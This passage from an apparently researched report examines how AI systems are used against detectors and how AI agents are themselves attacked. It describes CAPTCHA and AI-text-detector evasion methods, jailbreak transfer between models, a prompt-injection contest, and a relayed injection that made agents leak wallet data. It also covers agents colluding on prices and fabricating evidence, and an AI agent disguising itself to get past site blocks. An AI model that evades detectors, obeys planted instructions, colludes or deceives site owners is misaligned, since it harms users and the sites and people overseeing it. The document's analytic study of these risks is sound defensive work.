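These figures are weaker evidence of learned evasion than they look. The agent seems to have practised reaching a target on the simulated grid rather than raising Google's score. Akrout and colleagues also report no comparison with a simple script that moves the pointer along a similar path. How the pointer moved did make some difference, since Google flagged the agent in more than 20% of runs when it jumped ten pixels at a time.

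The browser mattered at least as much. Google always gave a low score to browsers run through Selenium, a common automation tool, even when a person was in control. Connecting through Tor, which hides a user's IP address, gave a score of 0.3. A browser signed in to a Google account scored higher than one that wasn't. The researchers got their results by moving the mouse in an ordinary browser with separate software, which left none of Selenium's traces.

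The experiment tested Google's system in early 2019, and Google can change its scoring at any time, so the 97.4% is weak evidence about today's system. Browsing history still matters, however. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) report in *Robot Visions* that both current versions of reCAPTCHA assess the visitor's browser, cookies and browsing history, and that a visitor with a good record may never see a puzzle. In their tests, a browser with no history and no Google account consistently got a puzzle.

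### Image puzzles

When the score leaves doubt, the detector falls back on a puzzle, which is now easier to beat than the score. In 2016 Sivakorn and colleagues used a neural network to solve 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, taking 19 seconds each. A later team trained an image classifier on about 14,000 labelled pictures and reported solving nearly all the puzzles, although the classifier recognised only 13 kinds of object. Halligan, a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types of CAPTCHA, at $0.024 a puzzle.

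Sivakorn and Gottlieb removed both the training and the fee. They used two free models on a laptop without a dedicated graphics chip. The first, CLIP, measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, and it handled the puzzles made of nine separate photos. For each photo the solver computes

score = match with "a photo of [keyword]" − match with "a photo of something else"

and selects the photo if the score reaches a threshold. In their example the keyword is "cars" and the threshold 0.02. A photo of a car on a road matches the first text at 0.32 and the second at 0.28, so its score is 0.04 and the solver clicks on it. The second model, OWLv2, finds where an object is within a picture. It handled the puzzles that cut one photo into 16 squares, where a motorcycle may cover several.

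CLIP solved 58% of its puzzles and OWLv2 43.5%, yet the full system got through 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. Repeated tries probably explain most of the difference. In the mix of puzzles that the researchers collected, the two models would average about 53%. If attempts were independent and one correct answer were enough, a bot would pass about 90% of the time within three tries and 95% within four. (Google sometimes asks for several correct answers in a row, which makes the real calculation harder.)

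Sivakorn and Gottlieb also beat reCAPTCHA without writing any code, by giving an ordinary AI assistant instructions in plain English. At Halligan's prices, solving a puzzle costs about four cents, so opening 100,000 fake accounts would cost about $4,000 for the puzzles alone. Free models bring that cost close to zero, and in the break-even formula, a lower cost per encounter makes less lucrative fraud profitable.

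### Social media bots

In *Socialbots on Fire*, Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021) trained bots to evade a classifier that detects fake accounts. The classifier was trained on nearly 15,000 Twitter accounts, half of them bots, and used ten statistics about an account's activity, such as the number of replies and the ratio of retweets to tweets. On accounts it hadn't seen, it scored about 90% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed bots and false alarms.

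Each bot combined two RL agents. One chose whether to tweet, retweet, reply or mention someone, and the other chose which user to win over as a follower. The detector checked the bot after every 20 actions, and detection ended the run. The bot's overall objective was

reach × (1 + time until detection)

where reach is the number of users that its posts would spread to. Under this formula, a bot that reaches 500 users and lasts 20 steps scores 10,500, while one that reaches 300 users and lasts 60 steps scores 18,300. Patience therefore pays. The trained bots won over ordinary users first and approached influential accounts later, when they had enough followers to be persuasive. Going after a popular account early takes repeated messages, which makes the activity record look odd.

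Le and colleagues trained the bots on artificial networks in runs of 60 steps and tested them on 90 real networks of Twitter users who had shared a news story. After winning over every user in the network, which took about 2,000 steps, 98% of the trained bots were still undetected. Two other types of bot used the same activity agent but picked followers by standard methods, and 64% and 56% of these stayed undetected.

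A detector that does well on ordinary bots thus caught about 2% of the ones trained against it. But it was not updated during the experiment, and it used only activity counts. To limit misuse, Le and colleagues didn't test their bots on a real detection service, and they acknowledge that a detector could also examine what an account posts and whom it is connected to. Twitter has since become X, and bots can now use language models to write their posts. Detectors can use that text as an extra signal, though evaders can train against text detectors too.

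### AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, rewarding it for text that a detector scored as less likely to be machine-written. A penalty for straying from the original model kept its writing fluent. In less than a day of training, the AUROC of an OpenAI detector fell from 0.84 to 0.62. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. *AuthorMist* (2025) describes a similar method for rewriting existing text, also with detector scores as the reward.

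The attacker doesn't need to see inside the detector. In *StealthRL* (2026), a rewriting model sees only the detector's confidence that a text is machine-made. If x is the original text and y the rewritten one, the attack succeeds when

p(y) < τ and similarity(x, y) > δ

Here p is the detector's confidence, τ is the level at which it raises an alarm, and δ is the minimum similarity in meaning that the attacker will accept. Without the second condition, the model could evade the detector by writing something unrelated. The attacker can't use the first condition without querying the detector, so it matters whether evasion learned on one detector works on others.

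*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its rewriting model evaded several detectors, but that where the attack was strongest depended on which detector was used as the reward. A school or publisher that keeps its choice of detector private therefore keeps some advantage.

In a 2026 competition, some teams submitted detectors and others submitted text meant to evade them, without access to the final detectors. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry trained against a detector from the previous round. The model reached high evasion rates by writing more simply, which this kind of detector overlooks, but its style did not become more human. If developers respond by training detectors to flag simple prose, the detectors may wrongly flag the work of people who write simply, such as language learners.

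Results from 2026 differ on how much training an evader needs. In *StealthRL*, training a small set of added weights on a model with 4 billion parameters was enough. Team DArgk found that approach much less effective and had to retrain the whole model. The tasks also differed, since *StealthRL*'s model rewrote existing text and Team DArgk's wrote its own.

### How evasion hurts people

Most visitors to most websites are people, so even a low false alarm rate can affect many of them. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 sessions, 50,000 from bots and 950,000 from people. Its detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. The bots then learn to evade it, and its catch rate falls to 30%. To catch 90% again, the owner has to lower the detection threshold so far that the detector flags 15% of people.

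| Detector | Bots stopped | Bots let in | People blocked | People among blocked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before evasion | 45,000 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 17% |
| After evasion | 15,000 | 35,000 | 9,500 | 39% |
| Stricter threshold | 45,000 | 5,000 | 142,500 | 76% |

The stricter threshold stops 30,000 more bots but also blocks 133,000 more people, about 4.4 for each extra bot. That is worth it only if a bot costs the site more than 4.4 times as much as a lost customer. A ticket seller facing bots that buy up a whole concert might accept that, but a news site probably wouldn't.

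The result depends on the share of bots. If half of the sessions were bots, the same strict detector would stop 450,000 bots and block 75,000 people, so only 14% of the blocked sessions would belong to people. A login page under attack may have a similar share of bots, so a site owner may sensibly use a strict threshold there and a loose one on the home page.

Sites often show suspicious visitors a puzzle instead of blocking them. If bots solved puzzles as often as Sivakorn and Gottlieb's did, 41,670 of the 45,000 flagged bots would still get in. The site would stop 3,330 bots and make 142,500 people solve a puzzle, about 43 people for each bot. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA's users, values the time people have spent on it at more than $6.1 billion in wages and recommends that websites stop using it.

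False alarms also fall on some people much more than others. Someone who uses Tor, clears their cookies or has no Google account looks more like a bot in every session. Reputation checks that penalize new bots penalize these people for the same reasons, but they may pass a bot that runs on a stolen account with years of history.

### Signed bots and decoy pages

A site can avoid some of this guessing by asking programs to identify themselves. The traditional way is the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser or bot. But a program can put any text there, including the name of an ordinary browser.

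Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare helped to develop, replaces the claim with a cryptographic signature:

1. A bot's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes on its own website.
2. The bot uses the private key to sign each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
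3. The site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.
4. The site then applies whatever rule it has set for that operator.

Nobody can forge the signature without the private key, and a copied signature fails on other sites and soon expires. But the signature proves only who runs the bot, not that it will behave. A bot can also still pose as a person by not signing its requests, since people don't sign theirs.

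Detecting the remaining bots may get harder if some bots sign their requests. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 bots in the example do so. The detector then has to find 30,000 bots among 980,000 unsigned sessions, or about 3% instead of 5%. With the strict threshold, 84% of the sessions it blocked would belong to people, compared with 76% before. But the site could now admit, limit or charge the 20,000 signed bots without guessing.

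Decoy pages catch some of the bots that don't sign their requests. In March 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which adds links, invisible to human visitors, that lead to pages of AI-generated text. A program that follows several of them is almost certainly a crawler, a bot that collects pages automatically, so this decoy, like those set for hacking agents, should cause few false alarms. It has little effect on an agent that navigates by screenshots, since that agent sees only what a person would see.

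### Cloudflare against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites with instructions for all bots to stay away, then asked Perplexity's service about them and received details of their content. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, it received requests that were labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac and were sent from addresses Perplexity didn't list as its own. Cloudflare removed the company from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

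Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling. Signing each request would help with the first point by letting Perplexity show which requests it had sent. The second is a question of policy, since a site may want to refuse a program whether or not a person sent it.

### Amazon against Perplexity

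Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't authorise such a tool. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's allegation that the assistant posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed to keep the assistant out.

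Perplexity was reluctant to identify its assistant because Amazon wanted the identification in order to block it. A signed identity would have had the same drawback. Operators will sign willingly only where a site treats recognised bots better than unknown visitors. Perplexity also claims that Amazon has its own commercial motive, because AI agents don't look at the ads on its pages, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

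On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, although Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that she thought it a close question. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold that month and overturned it on 4 August.

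The appeals court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had probably not broken the law. It added that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contacted the site directly. The ruling left Amazon free to sue over its terms of service.

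Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners must be able to set terms for AI agents, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, within a day of each other. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon also showed Muse's users a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions the users had agreed to.

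Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon blocked Muse without any signature, so an agent that doesn't identify itself can still be recognisable. But Amazon failed to keep Comet out by similar means, which suggests that recognition depends heavily on how each agent connects.

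On 1 December 2026, a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit over Perplexity's assistant but allowed the claims about its use on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims may depend on whether the assistant reaches Amazon through the customer's device or through Perplexity's servers, the distinction that decided the appeal.

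## Do competing agents built on the same model share the same weakness?

Rival companies often build their agents on the same few large, general-purpose models, called foundation models, so an exploit developed against one company's agent may also work on its competitors' agents. Copies of one model share most of their weaknesses, while different models share fewer, but still more than they would if their flaws were unrelated.

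*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 17 of 20 deployed agents in its case studies used closed commercial models, and that ten of the teams named models from Anthropic or OpenAI. In its wider survey, 59% of agents combined several models. Teams did this mainly to save money, for example by sending simple steps to a cheaper model, or to add a function such as speech, so a single model may still make every important decision in an agent.

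Different models can also be related. Many companies take a publicly released model and fine-tune it, training it further on their own data. Others use distillation, training one model to imitate another's answers. Even developers who train from scratch use much of the same public text.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.5% chance of failing in a given week, the rate at which strange sales tactics cost GPT-5 money in the coffee-bean game. On average five agents fail per week, whether or not their failures are linked. The difference is in how far a single week can stray from that average:

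| How the agents' failures are linked | Average failures per week | Standard deviation | A bad week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 2.2 | More than 15 fail less than once in 10,000 weeks |
| Ten models with 100 agents each, and each model's agents fail together | 5 | 22 | 100 or more fail about once in 20 weeks |
| One model, and all its agents fail together | 5 | 71 | All 1,000 fail once in 200 weeks |

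The standard deviation measures how far the count typically falls from its average. If n agents each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, then

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

and the standard deviation is its square root. With 1,000 agents, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 7.4.

The owner of one agent faces the same 0.5% risk in every row. The difference between rows matters to anyone who covers many agents' losses, such as an insurer or a marketplace that refunds cheated buyers. If each failure costs $100, the average bill is $500 a week in every row, but in the bottom row the marketplace pays nothing in most weeks and occasionally owes $100,000.

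Real copies of a model fall between the top and bottom rows because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same message can fool one copy and not another. Suppose a message that works at all works on 60% of copies, and the average failure rate is 0.5%. An attacker who sends the same message to all 1,000 agents would then fool around 600 of them with about one message in 120, and none with the rest.

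### The Go trap worked on other programs

KataGo's loop exploiter rarely beat Leela Zero (6.1% of games) or ELF OpenGo (3.5%), because it chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

People who understood the trap did much better. Wang and colleagues report that their Go expert beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 steps per move, far more than a program needs to beat any human. The expert also beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win. Other players have since used the trap against three more strong programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

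Several separately trained Go programs had the same weakness, probably because they all learn mostly from their own games. However, one exploiter could use it reliably only against KataGo. A company's agent may therefore share a flaw with a rival's agent even if it resists an exploiter built to beat the rival's agent. An attacker who understands why the exploit works may be able to adapt it.

### Jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning

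In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, a method that uses a model's weights to optimise a jailbreak prompt, and found that some of the prompts also worked on other models.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how much of this transfer comes from a shared origin. They took eight open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on five different datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. They then tested jailbreaks on the 40 resulting models, using 100 harmful requests. The table averages their results for GCG:

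| What the attacker optimised the prompt on | Average success against the fine-tuned models |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model itself | 50% |
| The public model it came from | 22% |
| A set of models chosen without knowing the origin | 13% |

Knowing the origin helped on average, but the general set did better for two of the eight families, slightly for one and much better for the other. A stronger method, which Tan and colleagues designed to find prompts that survive fine-tuning, averaged 76% without any access to the target. A company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private therefore gets much less protection from secrecy than it might expect. But the fine-tuning in these tests taught ordinary skills, and also training a model against attacks might remove more of the inherited weakness.

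Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict transfer between any two models. They gave 20 open models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded which 100 other prompts each model represented as closest to a given one. Their similarity score is

similarity = neighbours that both models list / neighbours that either model lists

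If two models each list 100 neighbours and 60 are the same, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Angell and colleagues then tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. When two models had a high similarity score, a jailbreak's strength against one was always a good predictor of its success against the other. Some pairs with low scores also shared jailbreaks.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. They trained a model from one family to imitate a model from another, using only the second model's answers to harmless questions. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks written for the imitator worked better on the original. An attacker could use this method to build a practice copy of a commercial model from its ordinary replies. The result also suggests that a company that distils a cheap agent from a stronger model may copy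 some of the stronger model's weaknesses, although the study measured transfer only from the imitator to the original.

### The same attacks against thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that provides a large test of whether attacks transfer between agents. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that 13 models would read. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, left no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

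The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. How well an attack transferred depended on which model it had originally beaten:

| Model that the attacks first beat | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (original target) | 44–81% |
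| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model usually worked on the others, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely worked on a robust one. Jain and colleagues found a similar imbalance between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was the only other model whose attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against Opus 4.5, which suggests that models from the same developer share weaknesses that other developers' models lack.

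Some attacks needed almost no adaptation. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the agent it was in a simulated environment with a control panel, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier contest, also found that most attacks suited one model and one task, but a sizeable minority worked on several models after small changes.

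These figures probably overstate transfer between real agents. Participants could adapt a trick that had worked on one model to another, so some attacks had in effect been refined against several models. Participants also saw the whole conversation that preceded the planted text, which a real attacker seldom would. The top row of the table is based on only 44 replayed attacks, all from Opus 4.5.

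In the contest, the same tactics also worked much more often against some agents than others. A company that replaced Qwen3 VL with Opus 4.5 would stop about 95% of these recorded attacks. General ability predicted little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi.

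### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

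Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair, while coming from the same company added only about two points.

Some of this agreement may come from the test questions themselves. A well-written question has one especially tempting wrong answer, and people fall for it too. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on an answer that the test marks as an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

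These correlations limit how much an agent's owner gains by asking several models and combining their answers. If n forecasts are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. A majority vote can even do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed it because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

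If two models make the same mistake on a test, that is weaker evidence that they share an exploitable weakness than if the same attack works on both. In the prompt-injection contest, Opus 4.5 resisted almost all the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL. Safety training differs between companies, and it seems to make models differ more than their answers to ordinary questions suggest.

### Copies that choose alike

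Copies of one model make the same choices as well as the same mistakes. In its August 2026 article about the three agents fighting over a server, Anthropic also reports several cases of agents making the same choice without being told to. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

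In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Agents built on the same model are easy for an outsider to predict. Someone who ran a single copy would have had a good chance of guessing the branch name that most of the 30 agents chose. Similarly, a seller could test listings on its own copy of a popular shopping model and learn what many of its customers' agents would prefer, without interacting with any of them.

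Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each agent sold goods with the same wholesale cost of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices "to the penny" by reading a public board of listings.

Anthropic calls both results collusion. The first clearly is, since the agents discussed it. The price matching is less clear, because sellers who compete hard on identical goods also end up at the same price, just above cost. A matched price well above 10 would be evidence of collusion and would hurt buyers, but Anthropic doesn't give the price. A rival could also exploit sellers that always copy the board, for example by posting a very low price for a few items so that every copy cuts its own price.

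Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real use, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### A message that spreads itself

When agents can message one another, an attacker doesn't need to reach each one directly. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents all ran on OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, but had different instructions and memories.

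In one test, the researchers sent one agent a single message framed as a relay game. It asked the agent to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and pass on the same instructions. All six agents in the test group received the message, disclosed the data and forwarded the instructions. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' owners paid for.

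The test did not show a message spreading through the whole platform. It does suggest that most of these agents would have complied. If each agent complied with probability r, independently of the others, all six would do so with probability r⁶:

| Chance that each agent complies | Chance that all six comply | Average number of agents a chain reaches before one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 1 |
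| 90% | 53% | 9 |
| 99% | 94% | 99 |

The last column assumes an unlimited supply of new agents. It shows how much a shared weakness helps such a message spread, since the message would usually die out almost at once if half the agents refused. But such a message spreads slowest when each agent writes to only one other. If each infected agent wrote to three others, the number of infected agents would tend to grow whenever more than a third of those contacted complied. Microsoft Research didn't repeat the test with models from another developer, so the result can't show how much of the spread came from the agents' common origin.

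False claims also spread. The researchers got one agent to post an invented accusation against another and prompted a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents made up evidence. In a third test, three fake auditors contacted an agent and named one another as references, so any attempt to check the story led back to the attacker. Many agents gave up private information. A few refused, and one pointed out that several auditors backing the same story did not prove they were genuine.

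Resistance also spread between agents. One agent wrote a long post about privacy that became popular, and others later used its language when refusing attacks that had worked before.

### Is a shared model worse overall?

Economists and computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can do harm even when the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other. Each firm can rank candidates with its own private algorithm or with a more accurate public one. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the public algorithm whatever the other does, but the two firms together hire better people if both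 use their private ones. This is because a second firm using the same algorithm repeats the first firm's mistakes instead of adding the new information a different ranking would provide.

Kim and colleagues tested a related worry with real language models by simulating up to 20 firms, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, all 20 would reject the same person only about 0.3% of the time. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, so good judges would also agree to reject them.

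Later work makes the case against monoculture look weaker, at least in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems "to not pose a grave risk". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whichever algorithms firms use. They accept that varied algorithms bring in more information if each is as accurate as the shared one, but argue that a single algorithm's faults may be easier to find and remove because outcomes depend directly on one ranking.

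Raghavan worked on both the 2021 paper and this reply, which are compatible. Neither answers the question for competing agents, because in hiring nobody searches for the algorithm's errors to profit from them. Hedden and Raghavan discuss applicants who try to game a ranking, and note that one algorithm can be an easier target than several. They suggest combining many algorithms into one score, though they doubt that this is practical. The high error correlations between language models are another reason for doubt.

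Whether a shared model leaves its users better or worse off depends partly on how quickly the attacker moves. Suppose that 1,000 agents are in use, an exploit works on 60% of the copies of the model it targets and on no other model, and a developer notices a flaw after 50 losses and needs two more days to fix it. The table compares the total number of agents that lose money:

| Attack | All agents on one model | 100 agents on each of ten models |
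|---|---|---|
| One exploit, 100 agents a day | 170 | 60 |
| One exploit, all agents at once | 600 | 60 |
| A separate exploit for each model, 100 agents a day, one model at a time | 170 | 600 |

The shared model does better only in the bottom row, where the attacker has ten exploits and works slowly. The first victims' losses lead to a repair that protects everyone else, while each of the ten smaller groups using different models has to discover its own flaw. Against an attacker with one exploit, variety limits the damage. The table favors variety by assuming that exploits never transfer between models. If the attacker develops the exploit on the most robust of the ten models, as in the contest, it may well work on many of the others.

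Fixing a weakness in a new version of a model may also leave some agents exposed. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that a new model can break the instructions and tests a team built for the old one, and that some teams keep running the old version alongside it. Attackers may then be able to use the upgrade to find weaknesses in the agents still running the old version.

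## Which lessons from games fail in open competition?

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo in a two-player, zero-sum game. The victim's policy never changed, and the attacker could run the victim's network on any position but could win only by making legal moves. Few contests between deployed agents meet all of these conditions. Some of the differences protect the victim, while others give an attacker opportunities that Go doesn't.

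### Practice costs money and leaves records

The strongest exploiter of KataGo trained on about a million games, all on the researchers' own computers. At the five cents an encounter assumed earlier, a million negotiations with someone else's agent would cost $50,000. They would also give that agent's owner a million transcripts. From a small sample, the owner might notice one customer trying variations on the same lie, block that customer and use the transcripts to train a better agent.

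An exploiter can avoid much of this. In the bargaining game that Piche and colleagues designed, the learner began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 3,200 games, which would cost only $160 at the same price. An exploiter can also practise privately on an open model before contacting the real victim. Wang and colleagues suggest an attacker could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. Costs and records therefore protect a victim best when attackers have no similar system to practise on.

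### The victim can refuse, check or ask a person

A shopping agent can buy elsewhere if an offer looks suspicious, whereas KataGo can't leave a suspicious game without losing it. A dishonest seller therefore has to keep its offer looking better than the alternatives. The shopping agent can also check a claim before acting on it, if someone other than the seller can confirm it.

How often an agent asks a person for approval depends on how its owner sets it up. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy for agents that handle money. At the lowest, the agent only gives advice. At the next, it carries out approved types of transaction within strict limits, and a person decides the exceptions. At the two highest, nobody approves individual transactions. An exploiter can also avoid review by staying under a limit. If an agent needs permission to spend more than $100, a dishonest seller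 can charge $95 one day and $95 again the next.

Attackers can also target an agent's human supervisor. A Google DeepMind paper lists this as one of six categories of traps for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary of an offer may approve it for the same false reasons that convinced the agent.

### Penalties and repairs

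A failed attack on KataGo uses only the attacker's computing time. A marketplace can close a cheat's account or keep its deposit. A victim can also go to court, although prosecutors won no lasting conviction in either the Timber Hill case or the sandwich-bot case. The victim's owner can also fix the flaw before the exploiter has earned back its costs.

Both protections are weaker if the payment is final. Mao and colleagues note that research on language-model security often overlooks the irreversible transactions found in financial systems. A seller that can take the money and return under a new name loses little when its account is closed, and a repair made the next day doesn't recover the money.

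### When cooperation earns more

In a zero-sum game, a best response always takes as much as possible from the other side. When both sides can profit, the best response may be to cooperate, but only if the victim's strategy makes greed less profitable than cooperation.

Piche and colleagues trained agents to do this with a method called Advantage Alignment. During training, it reinforces moves that help the other player when recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and moves that hurt the other player when they have gone badly. The resulting agents cooperate, punish a greedy partner and return to cooperation when the partner does. The table shows what two kinds of agent earned per round in Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game described earlier:

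| Partner | Greedy agent earns | Cooperative agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always cooperates | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| Agent trained with Advantage Alignment | 30.0 | 37.1 |

Greedy play scores slightly higher than cooperation against a partner that never punishes it, but 7.1 points lower against one that does. This explains why a learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent ended up cooperating with it.

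Two of the method's eight training runs produced greedy agents, and the cooperative agents still exploited partners that never punished them, earning 44.9 to the partner's 37.1. The method also depends on repeated dealings. An agent that buys one used car from a stranger has no later round in which to punish a lie, so it needs a reputation system or a court to punish the seller.

### Words offer more moves than a board

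A Go player has at most 362 choices on a turn, one for each point on the board and one for passing. A message of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^80 forms. Most are nonsense, but no developer can train an agent against all the sensible ones.

KataGo was better prepared for adversaries than most deployed agents because it trained through self-play. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and train them away, so the remaining ones should be hard to find. According to Piche and colleagues, developers train today's language agents as if other agents were a fixed part of the environment, so these agents may still have weaknesses that self-play would have removed.

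Open competition allows some moves that have no equivalent in Go, such as insults, which would have no effect on the Go program KataGo. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests buyers against a seller told to insult them. The buyer trained to bargain still earned a reward of 0.501, down from 0.766 with the ordinary seller, while the most capable general-purpose models earned less than a third of 0.501.

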